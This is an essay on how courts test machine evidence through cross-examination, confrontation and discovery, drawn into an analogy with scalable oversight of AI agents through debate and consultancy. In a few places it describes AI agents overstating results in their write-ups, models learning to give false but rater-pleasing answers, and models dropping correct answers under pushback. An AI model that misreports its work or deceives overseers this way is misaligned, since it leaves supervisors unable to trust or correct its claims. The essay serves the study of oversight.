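# Cross-Examination and the Contestability of AI Claims: What Courts Have Learned About Challenging Machines

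## What is cross-examination, and what does it have to do with overseeing AI?

Cross-examination is the questioning of a witness by the opposing side. It is a central part of trials in common-law countries such as the United States and England, where the two parties, rather than the judge, find and test most of the evidence. Lawyers developed it for human witnesses, who take an oath and answer questions in court, but much of the evidence in a modern trial comes from software, which does neither. People who supervise advanced AI systems face a similar problem when something important depends on a system's claim and nobody can easily check it.

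Suppose police find a mixture of several people's DNA on a weapon. A laboratory analyzes the data with probabilistic genotyping software, which estimates how strongly the data support the presence of a given person's DNA. The result is a likelihood ratio of one million, meaning the data are a million times more probable if the accused contributed to the mixture than if an unknown person did. The accused says he never touched the weapon. He can't redo the calculation by hand, and the company that sells the program may treat its code as a trade secret. In *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), a Legal Aid lawyer in New York described regularly seeing defendants go without information they could have used in cross-examination because of trade secrecy. Defendants have gone to court over access to such programs, sometimes successfully.

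Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can run code and carry out long tasks alone, spends two days on a research question and reports that a new training method beats the old one by 12%. Its supervisor has a four-page write-up and the logs of several hundred experiments, but no time to read the logs. The method may well work, but the agent may have compared it with a badly tuned version of the old method or left out the runs that went wrong. Agents' write-ups have overstated results before.

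The accused at least has a lawyer, a judge and rules about what the other side must provide, but someone supervising an AI has no such protections unless somebody creates them.

### The parts of adversarial testing

In an adversarial trial, the side that calls a witness questions that witness first, and the answers are the direct testimony. In the DNA case, an analyst states that the laboratory compared the sample with the accused's profile, and gives the ratio. The other side's lawyer then cross-examines the analyst and may ask leading questions, which contain the answer the lawyer wants ("You didn't check the settings that day, did you?"). The lawyer uses them to bring out what the direct testimony omitted, such as an assumption in the calculation or an innocent explanation for the result.

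Impeaching a witness means showing that the witness should not be believed, for example because they told a different story last year. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rules of Evidence* (2021) lists separate federal rules for criminal convictions and prior statements, and bias and bad eyesight are other familiar grounds. Impeachment takes away a reason to believe the testimony, but it doesn't prove the testimony false, since a habitual liar may really have seen the robbery. Similarly, a supervisor who catches an AI agent giving two incompatible accounts of the same experiment on a training method has grounds to distrust the agent's report, but she still doesn't know whether the method works.

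To confront a witness with an earlier statement, a lawyer must first have the statement. Lawyers get such material through discovery, the duty to hand relevant material to the other side before trial. It might include a human expert's laboratory notes, or a program's settings, validation studies or code. In *Machine Testimony*, the legal scholar Andrea Roth (2017) suggests going further and letting litigants run a program on their own inputs before trial, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to a human expert.

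Access to evidence is of little use to someone who can't interpret it, so parties call their own experts to examine it and testify about what they found. With software, this examination may matter more than a lawyer's questions in court. An analyst can only answer from what they know, and Roth points out that human experts often do little more than pass on a machine's output. Cross-examining them can look like scrutiny while leaving the machine that produced the claim unexamined.

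Sometimes testing doesn't settle the matter, and then the burden of proof determines who loses. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so the accused need only leave the jury with a reasonable doubt, not show that the DNA program erred. In most civil suits, the claimant has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The supervisor needs a default too. Someone has to decide before Friday whether the laboratory will adopt the method if she can neither confirm nor refute the agent's result by then. Otherwise, a claim that nobody could check may be treated the same as one that passed every check.

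The last part is a neutral decision-maker, a judge or jury with no stake in the outcome. Trials need one because the cross-examiner's job is to win rather than to find the truth, so someone else has to weigh what the two sides present. The person supervising an AI agent often has to be both cross-examiner and judge, and she isn't neutral if her own project depends on the agent's result.

### Four ways testimony can fail

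Lawyers have a standard list of what can go wrong between an event and a witness's statement about it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, a memorandum on the American rules, put the first three items as questions:

- **Perception.** Did the witness in fact perceive the event, accurately and fully?
- **Memory.** Has the witness kept an accurate picture of it, or constructed something since?
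- **Narration.** Did the witness use words in their ordinary sense?

The fourth is sincerity, or whether the witness means to tell the truth. The official notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) treat sincerity as merely an aspect of the other three. Roth keeps it separate, and there is good reason to do so for AI. Courts are wary of hearsay, a statement made outside the hearing and offered to prove that its contents are true, because nobody can question the absent speaker about any of the four.

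Both programs and language models can have the first failure. Roth calls the machine version "analytical error", because people disagree about whether machines perceive anything. DNA software works from a graph of peaks, and somebody has to set the height at which a peak counts as a genetic marker rather than noise. If that height is set badly, the rest of the calculation starts from a wrong picture of the sample. A language model can misread a table in a log file, or describe a file it never opened.

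Roth's claim that machines do not suffer memory loss seems right for a DNA program, since the laboratory can keep the input and run it again, but wrong for a language model. A language model does not store its training as records to look up, and it can confidently cite an article that nobody wrote. During a long task, an agent may also work from its own summary of the earlier steps because the original text no longer fits within what the model can take in at once. The committee's worry about a memory constructed after the event applies rather well here.

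Narration fails when speaker and listener attach different meanings to the same words. Roth imagines an eyewitness who is "damn sure" about a suspect and means by it about 80% certain, while the jury takes it to mean 99%. Likelihood ratios invite a worse mistake. A ratio of one million does not mean that the odds are a million to one that the accused's DNA is in the mixture. To get those odds one multiplies the ratio by the odds that the other evidence supports:

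odds after the DNA result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

If the other evidence put the odds at 1 to 100,000, the result raises them to 10 to 1. That is strong evidence, but it leaves about a one in eleven chance that the DNA is someone else's. With an AI agent, the problem may be an ambiguous word like "verified", which could mean that the agent ran an independent test or that it reread its own code.

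Machines can have a problem similar to insincerity, even though a program has no feelings to misrepresent. Engineers at Volkswagen wrote software that made diesel cars report misleading emissions figures during pollution tests, which Roth classes as falsehood by human design. A machine may also learn to produce false output, without anyone intending it, if doing so helps to reach the goal its designers set. Language models are open to this because developers train them partly on ratings of their answers, and a false answer that pleases the rater can earn as much reward as a true one. A supervisor doesn't need to decide whether this counts as "lying". Roth argues that the need to test a source's credibility depends on whether testing makes decisions more accurate, not on whether the source is capable of moral judgement.

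Cross-examination, however, needs a witness who can answer. Roth's later essay, *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, groups machine output with information from animals and statements by absent speakers, as evidence whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose. Language models are an exception, because anyone can question one for as long as they like. But the model's answers come from the same process that produced the claim, and it cannot be charged with perjury.

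### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems whose work the overseer cannot fully check without help. The overseer, which may be a person, a team or a weaker model, decides whether to accept what the system says or does. The methods are called scalable because researchers hope they will keep working as the systems become more capable than their overseers.

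Debate is one such method. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge decides between them. Each system is meant to point out flaws in the other's case that the judge alone would have missed.

The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong. The judge may question the system but doesn't hear from an opponent.

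Debate thus resembles a trial with an expert on each side, while consultancy resembles a trial where only one side has an expert and the judge must cross-examine that expert. The simplest versions of both lack discovery, so the judge sees what the systems put into their arguments and cannot demand anything else.

### When is a claim contestable?

A claim is contestable when a challenger

1. knows of the claim,
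2. has access to what lies behind it,
3. is able to test it, and
4. faces a decision-maker who will act on a successful challenge.

The accused in the DNA case meets the first condition, because the prosecution has to present the ratio in court, but he has trouble meeting the second. The supervisor, by contrast, may have every log but lacks the time or skill to test them. She may not fully meet even the first condition, because the headline result rests on many smaller claims (that the data loaded correctly, that the old method was tested fairly) which may never appear in the write-up.

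Most published accounts of contestability concern decisions about people, such as a refused loan or a cancelled benefit, so they need some adapting to fit factual claims. Part of the idea is already law for US government decisions. *Challenging the Machine*, which covers government AI systems, describes contestability as a right to know why the government is making a decision and an opportunity to challenge it. It argues that the Constitution's Due Process Clause requires both for many government decisions.

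Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right of this kind for AI decisions more widely, including those of private companies. They sort the possible designs into four archetypes along two axes, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) sets out in detail. The first axis separates contestation rules, which fix matters such as notice and deadlines in advance, from contestation standards, which only declare that a right to contest exists and leave the details to later decision-makers. The second separates procedural schemes, which give people a process, from substantive ones, which also give them specific grounds for complaint. An AI laboratory could also choose between a rule and a standard. "Staff may question AI-generated results" is a standard, and it takes little effort to adopt. A rule would specify which results are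 open to challenge, for how long, and who must rerun the experiment.

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, drew the steps of a challenge out of 65 public submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed the research literature and arrived at five features that a system should have and six practices for its developers. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, went at it from the other end and listed five ways in which a challenge can fail. All three line up fairly well with the four conditions:

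| Condition | Lyons and colleagues | Alfrink and colleagues | Failures listed by Stewart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knows of the claim | Notice of the decision and of the way to contest it | Notice, as part of the explanation | None that matches exactly |
| Has access | An explanation | Records of the model's state, inputs and decision rules | Opacity; explanation without evidence |
| Is able to test | An accessible process, with support for those who need it | Ways to change inputs and watch the output; tools for outside scrutiny | Explanation without evidence |
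| Faces a decision-maker who will act | Review, then a new decision or other redress | Reviewers with authority to change the decision | Evidence without forum; forum without standards; standards without remedies |

Most of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied call for the same review processes that already exist for human decisions. Some add that people need an explanation before they can contest a decision, but give little detail about what it should contain. An explanation alone doesn't meet the third condition. In Stewart's example, a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 has an explanation of sorts, but she can't verify the score or find out what would have changed it. Stewart proposes a right to submit modified inputs and see whether the outcome changes, which doesn't require the company to reveal how its model works internally. The AI supervisor could do something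 similar by rerunning the comparison with the old method properly tuned.

The person with the grievance does not have to do the testing. Mansi and Riedl (2024), in *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability*, describe lawyers as go-betweens for people harmed by an AI system. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, allow the challenger to be another automated system. Alfrink and colleagues include a safeguard that is already close to debate, in which a second system outside the organisation's control processes the same decisions and a human reviews any disagreements. But they also relay the view that a real challenge needs an exchange of reasons, which a machine cannot offer because it can explain only how it reached a decision, not why the decision is right. That view is harder to maintain now that language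 models give reasons on request, though those reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer.

The published accounts fit AI oversight least well on motive. They can mostly assume a willing challenger, since someone who has lost a benefit has good reason to complain. A supervisor, however, is glad to see an agent's good result, so someone has to be given the job of doubting it. That person also needs real power. Alfrink and colleagues warn that a human at the end of the chain may be no safeguard if they lack the authority to overrule the system or have no information beyond what it provided.

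## Does cross-examination expose false or mistaken testimony?

Cross-examination owes much of its reputation to John Henry Wigmore, an American scholar of evidence law who called it the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Judges often quote the line, and *The Great Engine That Couldn't* (Epstein, 2007) reports 411 hits for it in a database of US court decisions. In *Watkins v. Sowders* (1981), the US Supreme Court relied on cross-examination to protect defendants from mistaken eyewitnesses. Other courts have refused to hear psychologists testify about the weaknesses of memory because they believed a good cross-examination would expose those weaknesses anyway.

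Wigmore thought cross-examination could show that testimony was untrue and bring out facts that the witness knew but had left out of the direct testimony. Some psychologists have tested whether witnesses' answers become more accurate under cross-examination, and others have tested whether watching it helps people tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. The second kind of study matters more for a trial, since a jury can discount an answer that a lawyer has obviously bullied out of a witness. But the first shows more clearly how the questioning affects the witness.

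### What happens to a witness's answers

Much of the research on how cross-examination affects answers concerns children, and *Disorder in the courtroom?* (Zajac, O'Neill and Hayne, 2012) reviews it. In 2003, Zajac and Hayne ran the first experiment to model its questions on real court transcripts. They took 5- and 6-year-olds on a surprise trip to a police station. In a videotaped interview six weeks later, each child described the visit and then answered four yes-or-no questions. After another eight months, the children watched their videos, and an interviewer tried to talk them out of all four answers, right or wrong. For example, if a child remembered trying on handcuffs, the interviewer said somebody must have told her to say so.

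Of these children, 85% changed at least one answer and a third changed all four. They were as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. By the end their accuracy was no better than chance, even among the children whose first answers had all been right.

Neither the eight-month delay nor the suggestibility of 5-year-olds explains the whole effect. In a later experiment, cross-examination reduced accuracy just as much when it took place one to three days after the first interview. Children aged 9 and 10 resisted better and, unlike the younger ones, were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but they still changed 43% of their right answers. O'Neill and Zajac also compared cross-examined children with children who heard the original questions again. Accuracy fell in both groups, but several times further under cross-examination.

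Adults also change both right and wrong answers under cross-examination. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) showed adults a video of a crime, and half of them then picked up false details in a discussion with a fellow witness. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined everyone on four points, knowing which answers would help a fictitious client. 73% changed at least one of the four answers, though nobody changed all of them, and overall accuracy fell by 26%. Because everyone was cross-examined, ordinary forgetting may account for some of the loss. Jack and Zajac (2014) compared two types of questioning and found that accuracy fell further between two interviews when the second used cross-examination-style questions than when it used simple ones.

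One reason people abandon a right answer is compliance. A week after the cross-examination, a different adult, who had been on the trip with the children, asked them the original questions again, and their accuracy returned to its earlier level. The children still remembered the visit and had gone along with the cross-examiner's version without coming to believe it.

Confusing wording by itself can also make testimony less accurate. In a study by Kebbell, Evans and Johnson (2010), adults who were asked questions such as "Is it not true that the woman did not go into the house?" were 41% less accurate than adults who were asked simple versions. Witnesses may not notice that they have misunderstood a question. In an experiment that Zajac and colleagues describe, when children believed they had understood a question in "lawyerese", they actually had only 54% of the time.

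Leading questions seem to harm testimony less consistently than confusingly worded ones, at least for adults. In two online experiments from 2022, adults mostly kept their answers when a written question suggested a different one, but questions containing "not" often confused them. The adults may have resisted the leading questions because it is easier to disagree with written text than with a barrister.

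Pressure of this kind does improve testimony if most of it was initially wrong. Suppose that questioning corrects half of all wrong answers but also turns 30% of right answers into wrong ones. Witnesses who start with 80 right answers out of 100 will lose 24 and gain 10, leaving 66. Witnesses who start with 20 will lose 6 and gain 40, leaving 54. At these rates, questioning reduces accuracy whenever more than 62.5% of the first answers are right.

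*The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports* describes an experiment with a similar result. Some children were coached to report a misdeed they had not seen, or to deny one they had. Cross-examination got the truth out of the coached children more often than repeating the original questions did, but it also led uncoached children to take back true accusations. So Wigmore was right about the liars, but a lawyer in court often can't be sure whether she is questioning a liar or an honest witness.

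### Witnesses who believe what they say

Epstein mainly argues that cross-examination works poorly on honest mistakes because it developed as a defense against lies. In the 1730s, judges in London began to let defense lawyers question prosecution witnesses. The Crown was then paying rewards to people who helped convict felons and granting immunity to criminals who testified against their accomplices, so there was good reason to worry about perjury. A liar knows the truth and has to hide it, so each further question is another chance to slip up. An eyewitness who has sincerely picked out the wrong man isn't hiding anything, because she doesn't know that she is wrong or what caused her mistake.

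Psychologists know a fair amount about what causes eyewitnesses to make mistakes. People are worse at recognizing faces of another race, severe stress impairs identification, and a gun draws the eyes away from the face of the person holding it. But the witness can't testify to these effects. If a lawyer asks whether she was terrified, she will say yes, and probably add that she will never forget that face. The jury may well believe her, so a lawyer who establishes that the robber was violent and armed may strengthen the case against his own client. In surveys that Epstein cites, 39% of potential jurors thought that violence during a crime made an eyewitness more reliable, and 37% thought the same of a weapon.

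Ronald Cotton's lawyer got about as much from cross-examination as anyone could hope for. The assault victim agreed that she had not been wearing her glasses during the attack, and that she had first picked out two men from a set of photographs. The jury convicted Cotton anyway, and DNA evidence later cleared him. A more skilled lawyer might not have saved him. In one experiment with mock juries (volunteers who play jurors), it made no significant difference whether beginners or skilled cross-examiners questioned the eyewitness.

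Mistaken identifications like the one in Cotton's case were involved in 61 of the first 70 DNA exonerations in the United States. But exonerations can't show how often cross-examination fails, because nobody keeps a list of the mistaken witnesses whom lawyers discredited. Epstein's sample exchanges are also weaker evidence than they seem, because he wrote the witnesses' answers himself.

Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2022), in *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, ran a fairer test, in which they knew which witnesses were mistaken. They showed 128 students a video of a man switching bags at an airport and asked them to pick him out from photographs. Half of the students saw photographs that did not include him, so anyone they picked was the wrong person. The experimenter told half of each group "Good job! You got the guy", a remark that tends to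 make witnesses more confident whether or not they are right. Every student then testified on video, and an interviewer cross-examined them about the remark. All 64 students who had heard the remark reported it, and 92% eventually conceded that it might have affected their testimony.

That concession, which most defense lawyers would welcome, had no detectable effect on the 128 people who watched the videos, half of whom saw the cross-examination. When witnesses had not heard the remark, viewers believed 70% of the accurate ones and 33% of the mistaken ones. When witnesses had heard it, those figures were 68% and 57%, so viewers had lost most of their ability to tell the two apart. That gap was 11 percentage points whether or not viewers saw the cross-examination. Lebensfeld and Smalarz suggest that viewers don't know how much damage a friendly remark can do. The result applies only to cross-examination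 on its own, since a real trial would add closing arguments and perhaps an expert on memory.

By contrast, an older experiment by Wells and colleagues (1979) found that people became better at telling accurate eyewitnesses from mistaken ones after watching an adversarial cross-examination. The witnesses were questioned either gently or adversarially. The adversarial questioning tried to draw out contradictions and sometimes included a false premise, such as a question about a jacket that the culprit had never worn.

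The kind of question probably explains some of the difference. Lebensfeld and Smalarz's interviewer asked witnesses to judge what had influenced them. The witnesses were poor judges of what had influenced their confidence, since those who denied any influence showed as much confidence inflation as those who admitted it. Asking about a false jacket tests the memory itself, but a lawyer can do this only if he already knows what the culprit was wearing.

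### Experts and bad science

Forensic analysts can also be sincere but mistaken, and a jury is even less likely to notice. In *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, Garrett and Neufeld (2009) read the trial transcripts of 137 people who had faced testimony from forensic analysts and were later exonerated by DNA testing. They found that in 82 of these trials, or 60%, prosecution analysts had given invalid testimony, meaning conclusions that misstated the empirical data or had no data behind them. A few rogue analysts can't explain this, since the Death Penalty Information Center puts the number responsible at 72, from 52 laboratories, practices or hospitals in 25 states.

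Microscopic hair comparison was among the most common kinds of evidence in those trials. In 2015 the FBI announced the first results of a review of its own examiners' testimony about hair, conducted with the Justice Department, the Innocence Project and an association of defense lawyers. The reviewers found scientifically unsupported statements in 257 (96%) of the 268 trials they had examined in which an examiner's testimony helped to incriminate the defendant. Microscopic comparison can show only that a hair might have come from the accused, but some examiners had told juries that it did, or had put a probability on the match that no data could justify. Testimony with a basic scientific error got through trial after trial, though this doesn't mean that 96% of the defendants were innocent, or even that the hairs came from other people.

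Garrett and Neufeld found that defense lawyers rarely cross-examined analysts about the invalid parts of their testimony and rarely had experts of their own, so we can't conclude from most of these cases that cross-examination fails. In the few cases where somebody did challenge the science, judges seldom gave relief. Defenders of cross-examination can reasonably reply that it works when the lawyer has an expert to explain the science and gets the analyst's records before the trial. The lawyer also needs to question the analyst who ran the test. The Southern Center for Human Rights, a nonprofit law office, told the Supreme Court in a 2026 brief that questioning a stand-in cannot expose that analyst's mistakes.

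Experiments with mock jurors have tested the part of this reply about expertise. Researchers write a cross-examination that targets a real flaw in an expert's study, then check whether jurors who hear it can tell the flawed study from a sound one. The results are mixed, as the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. Austin and Kovera (2015) found that an informed cross-examination helped jurors notice that a study had no control group. An earlier experiment, by Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999), found no such benefit when the study's flaw was that it did not measure what it was supposed to.

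Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* describes an experiment by Chorn and Kovera (2019) in which a psychologist testified about the results of an intelligence test. In one version, she openly admitted under cross-examination that the result could be invalid because she had tested only children whom school officials already thought might need remedial classes. In another, she conceded that the test's reliability was only average. Even with these concessions, the 192 mock jurors became no better at judging the quality of the test.

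Actual lawyers might not ask such good questions. When Kovera and her colleagues gave attorneys descriptions of sound and flawed studies, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, and the quality of the study made no difference. The attorneys rarely planned to raise the design flaws in cross-examination, and they planned to question the sound study's validity as often as that of the flawed ones. This is rational for someone whose job is to win, but it means a juror learns very little about a study's quality from seeing a lawyer attack it.

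Cross-examination can make jurors trust an expert less. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science*, presented jurors at a county courthouse with a hypothetical case in which the main prosecution witness was a forensic dentist. Jurors found him less credible after a cross-examination about the subjectivity of his judgments and about irrelevant information that could have biased him. Their reaction seems reasonable for bite-mark analysis, since one study found a false positive rate of 63.5%. But the same questions might also reduce trust in an expert whose methods are good.

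Calling a second expert often has the same indiscriminate effect. Levett and Kovera found that mock jurors who heard from an opposing expert came to doubt both experts and did not get better at weighing the evidence. Jones and Kovera (2015) had more success when the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws in the study and show how each one undermined the conclusion.

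### When cross-examination helped

In the experiments where cross-examination helped, the questioner usually had a definite fact to uncover or to check answers against. The coached children knew the truth and were holding it back. Wells and colleagues' questioner knew what the culprit had worn and could compare the witness's answer with that. At a trial, material from discovery can serve the same purpose. Even Epstein grants that a lawyer who has studied the witness's statements and visited the scene can usually make some headway. One technique is to break a robbery into small steps (he grabbed the bag, she turned, he punched her, she fell) to show the jury how briefly the witness could have looked at his face. This works because the witness knows the steps, but questioning her cannot reveal how stress affects memory, because she doesn't know that.

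The people listening must also understand what an answer means. Most of them can see the problem with a missing control group once a lawyer points it out, but that does not seem to be true of an unreliable test or an encouraging remark after a lineup. The reply to Epstein does not meet this requirement. Expert help and prior disclosure give the lawyer better questions, which may well produce damaging answers, but Lebensfeld and Smalarz's witnesses and Chorn and Kovera's psychologist gave damaging answers to no effect. Somebody also has to explain those answers to the jury. Epstein would have experts or judges do it, and he cites an experiment in which jurors cast fewer guilty votes before deliberating if their instructions summarized the research on eyewitness memory. That shows they became more cautious, though not necessarily more accurate. Jones and Kovera's demonstration is better evidence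 that explanation can help, but it is only one experiment.

Pressure without any such fact or explanation had the worst results. It led children and adults to abandon right answers as well as wrong ones, and language models also change correct answers when users push back. So when a witness changes an answer under pressure, that doesn't show the first answer was wrong, unless the questioner has an independent reason to think so.

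## How does evidence law treat a claim made by a machine?

A computer program can't take the stand, but American law has two other ways to test its output. The Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment gives anyone accused of a crime the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him", so whether it applies to machine evidence depends largely on whether a machine can be a witness. Judges also act as gatekeepers for expert evidence, and the side offering it must show the judge that it is reliable before a jury can consider it. Courts have almost always held that machines are not witnesses, and the gatekeeping rule clearly applies only when a human expert presents the machine's result, so some machine evidence gets very little testing.

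### Four cases about absent people

For decades, until *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use an absent person's statement if it seemed reliable enough. Michael Crawford had stabbed a man, and the prosecution played the jury a recording of what his wife, who did not testify, had told the police. The Court held that a judge's belief that such a statement is reliable can't replace cross-examination if the statement is "testimonial". *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* (Welton, 2024) explains that a statement is testimonial when its primary purpose was use in a later criminal case.

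In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the prosecution used a laboratory chemist's sworn certificate to prove that a substance was cocaine, and did not call the chemist to testify. The Court ruled that the accused had a right to question the chemist, partly because a chemist can commit fraud or have some other reason to report falsely.

In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), a drunk-driving case, the laboratory sent a colleague to testify in place of the analyst who had tested the blood sample. The state court had accepted this because it regarded the absent analyst as a "mere scrivener" who copied down the machine's number. The Supreme Court disagreed because the analyst had also certified things the machine had not reported, such as that the sample arrived with its seal unbroken. Justice Sotomayor noted in a separate opinion that the Court had not decided what should happen when the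 prosecution offers only the machine's output.

*Smith v. Arizona* (2024) dealt with a way around these rulings. A substitute expert gave his own opinion about some drugs based on the notes of an analyst who had left the laboratory. Jesse Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, summarizes the holding in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026): an expert may not disclose an absent analyst's testimonial statements to the jury, even if the stated purpose is only to explain the expert's opinion. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on the analyst's report without disclosing it, but most have said no.

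In each of these cases, the defendant won only the right to question a person. A chemist who swears that she cleaned and calibrated an instrument has made a statement that she must defend in court. If the laboratory buys an instrument that calibrates itself and prints its own report, there may be nobody to call as a witness. So as the machine does more of the work, the prosecution's duties could shrink even though the jury depends more on the machine.

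### Why courts say a machine is not a witness

In 2003, officers arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with illegally reentering the United States. He said he had been on the Mexican side, waiting for a smuggler's instructions. As Roth recounts, an officer testified that she had read her position from a GPS device and typed the coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a digital tack on a map north of the border.

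The federal appeals court agreed that the tack made a clear assertion, and that it would have been "classic hearsay" if a person had placed it by hand. But the hearsay rule covers only statements by a person, and the program had placed this tack automatically, which the judges confirmed by typing in the coordinates and getting the same tack. Any doubts about accuracy were a matter for authentication, the rule that a party must show its evidence is what the party claims it is. Because the tack wasn't hearsay, the Confrontation Clause didn't apply either.

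This seems right on the facts. Anyone can repeat the lookup for free, and the most likely mistakes were in the GPS reading or the typing, which the defense could ask the officer about. But courts apply the same reasoning to programs that nobody in the courtroom can rerun.

At Angelo Weeden's 2019 assault trial, Pennsylvania prosecutors used a report from ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection program, to show that he had fired twice at a particular place and time. A state appeals court held that nobody could cross-examine the report's source, because a computer had generated it and no one individual was its author. (It also found that the report's main purpose was not use in a prosecution, which alone would have defeated his claim.) Welton notes that one Massachusetts police station said the program worked less than half the time, and that ShotSpotter's staff routinely modified results at police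 request. In 2022 a New Mexico court likewise rejected a challenge to PopStats, a program that calculates DNA statistics, reasoning that a mathematical computation can't be testimonial. Seven years earlier, the FBI had discovered that PopStats had contained an error since 1999.

The prosecution had a better case in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), because the developer of the DNA software testified and the defense could cross-examine him. New York's highest court rejected the argument that the Confrontation Clause also required disclosure of the source code, the instructions that programmers write. A developer is about as good a witness as a program can have, because he can explain its assumptions and why he chose them. But if the code has a bug he doesn't know about, he is like the sincere eyewitness who picked the wrong man, and questioning him won't reveal the bug.

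Courts give two main reasons for this. The first is that "witness" means a person, which is a serious argument about the text, though critics like Roth don't think it settles the matter. The second is that a machine can't be cross-examined. This is an odd reason to admit the evidence, because courts exclude an absent person's statement for lack of cross-examination. Furman's committee similarly writes that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI because the rule's remedy is cross-examination, which doesn't work on an AI process. But that shows only that machine evidence needs a different remedy.

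Authentication is a weak remedy. A party usually has to offer only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is authentic, or that the process that made it gives accurate results. The judge doesn't have to be convinced. England has made it even easier to rely on computer evidence, through a legal presumption that the computer was working properly.

### What would it mean to confront a machine?

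Several legal scholars think the accused should get something more, though they disagree about what. Roth's proposal in *Machine Testimony* is the broadest. She accepts that machines can be "witnesses", but she doesn't want courts to exclude their output as hearsay. The oath and physical confrontation make no sense for a machine, and courts turned to machines because people are unreliable. She would instead give the jury the context it needs to judge the machine's credibility, which could include testing the software before anyone uses it on a case and disclosing the machine's "prior statements", such as the stored data from a breath-testing device. She would also consider jury instructions and rules that require corroborating evidence.

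Trial judges can't easily tell when a jury has enough context, though I doubt anyone would object to the jury having more.

Edward Cheng and Alex Nunn proposed a cleaner rule in their 2019 article *Beyond the Witness*. They distinguish "person-based" evidence, such as an eyewitness's account, from "process-based" evidence, such as a chemical test or a machine's records. People would still testify as they do now. For processes, the other side would get more discovery and could examine error rates and the results of black-box testing, which checks a system's outputs against known answers without looking inside. Cheng and Nunn think the Supreme Court got *Melendez-Diaz* wrong, because the drug test was a process and questioning the chemist was a waste of time.

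Roth replied in *Beyond Cross-Examination* that hardly any evidence comes from only one of these sources. The *Melendez-Diaz* certificate combined a machine's result with a chemist's assurance that the machine was clean and properly calibrated. In another case she cites, whether DNA data implicated the accused depended on an analyst's decision to override the FBI's default settings for reading it. Roth grants that a chemist will remember nothing about one test among many, so she would require the laboratory to keep its maintenance and contamination logs and hand them over.

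She also objects that Cheng and Nunn overrate the cross-examination of people. If error rates help a jury judge a machine, she argues, they should also help it judge a hair examiner. And an accused person facing an eyewitness would learn more from a video of the identification procedure than from questioning a witness who sincerely believes their own testimony. The experiments on eyewitnesses support her last point.

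The reply also shows a limit of black-box testing. Testers can give a DNA program samples from known people and count how often it wrongly includes someone. But if the program reports a likelihood ratio of 10 trillion, they can't easily check whether the true figure is 1 trillion, because they have no known correct ratio to compare it with. For that kind of output, Roth would have the developer disclose and test the program's main assumptions. Her objection to the person/process division is persuasive, but she acknowledges that it doesn't undermine most of Cheng and Nunn's tools.

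Welton assumes that a right to confront machines should exist and asks which form of that right would be useful against which machine. He sorts machines by their inputs, whether they learned from data, how complex their code is, how much discretion the operator has, and whether physical wear can change the results. Access to the source code might have exposed the error in PopStats, because programmers had written out its calculation. It would probably have helped Weeden little, because ShotSpotter learned to classify sounds from data, so he needed its error rates instead. For other machines, the defense might need testimony from the operator, or "tinkering", in which it runs the machine itself and compares the results with known facts.

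I find this the most useful of the proposals for getting at the truth, because the method of scrutiny depends on what could be wrong with the particular machine. It demands a lot of judges, who would have to understand each system well enough to match the remedy to it. It also depends on a right that almost all courts have refused to recognize, so Welton suggests that legislatures could act instead.

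Coleman (2026), in *Human Confrontation*, argues that none of these technical substitutes is enough, because confrontation also protects the dignity of the accused, who is entitled to have a human accuser face him. Code or error rates would not satisfy that right even if the machine were perfectly reliable. Coleman would treat a machine's output as testimonial where the police have replaced human analysts with machines in a way that undermines the right to confront. The prosecution would then have to call a "proximate witness", a person closely connected with the machine, or do without the evidence. Courts would choose that person based on involvement, knowledge, representativeness and responsibility. Someone who helped design a DNA-collecting robot and is responsible for its operation might qualify.

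This would close the loophole that full automation opens, and it might lead companies to design systems that some human can answer for. It is less promising as a way to find errors. The developer in *Wakefield* would probably have qualified as a proximate witness, so Coleman's basic rule would have given the defense nothing new. A less involved witness would be much like the colleague whom the Court rejected in *Bullcoming*, although with a machine there may be no better person to call. Coleman also mentions a "human-plus" version that requires both a human and the machine, which seems much stronger to me.

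Jeffrey Bellin makes the simplest proposal, which is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. His 2026 article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), deals with non-experts who repeat what an AI told them. No evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator, although it would be hearsay if the officer repeated the same conclusion from a neighbor.

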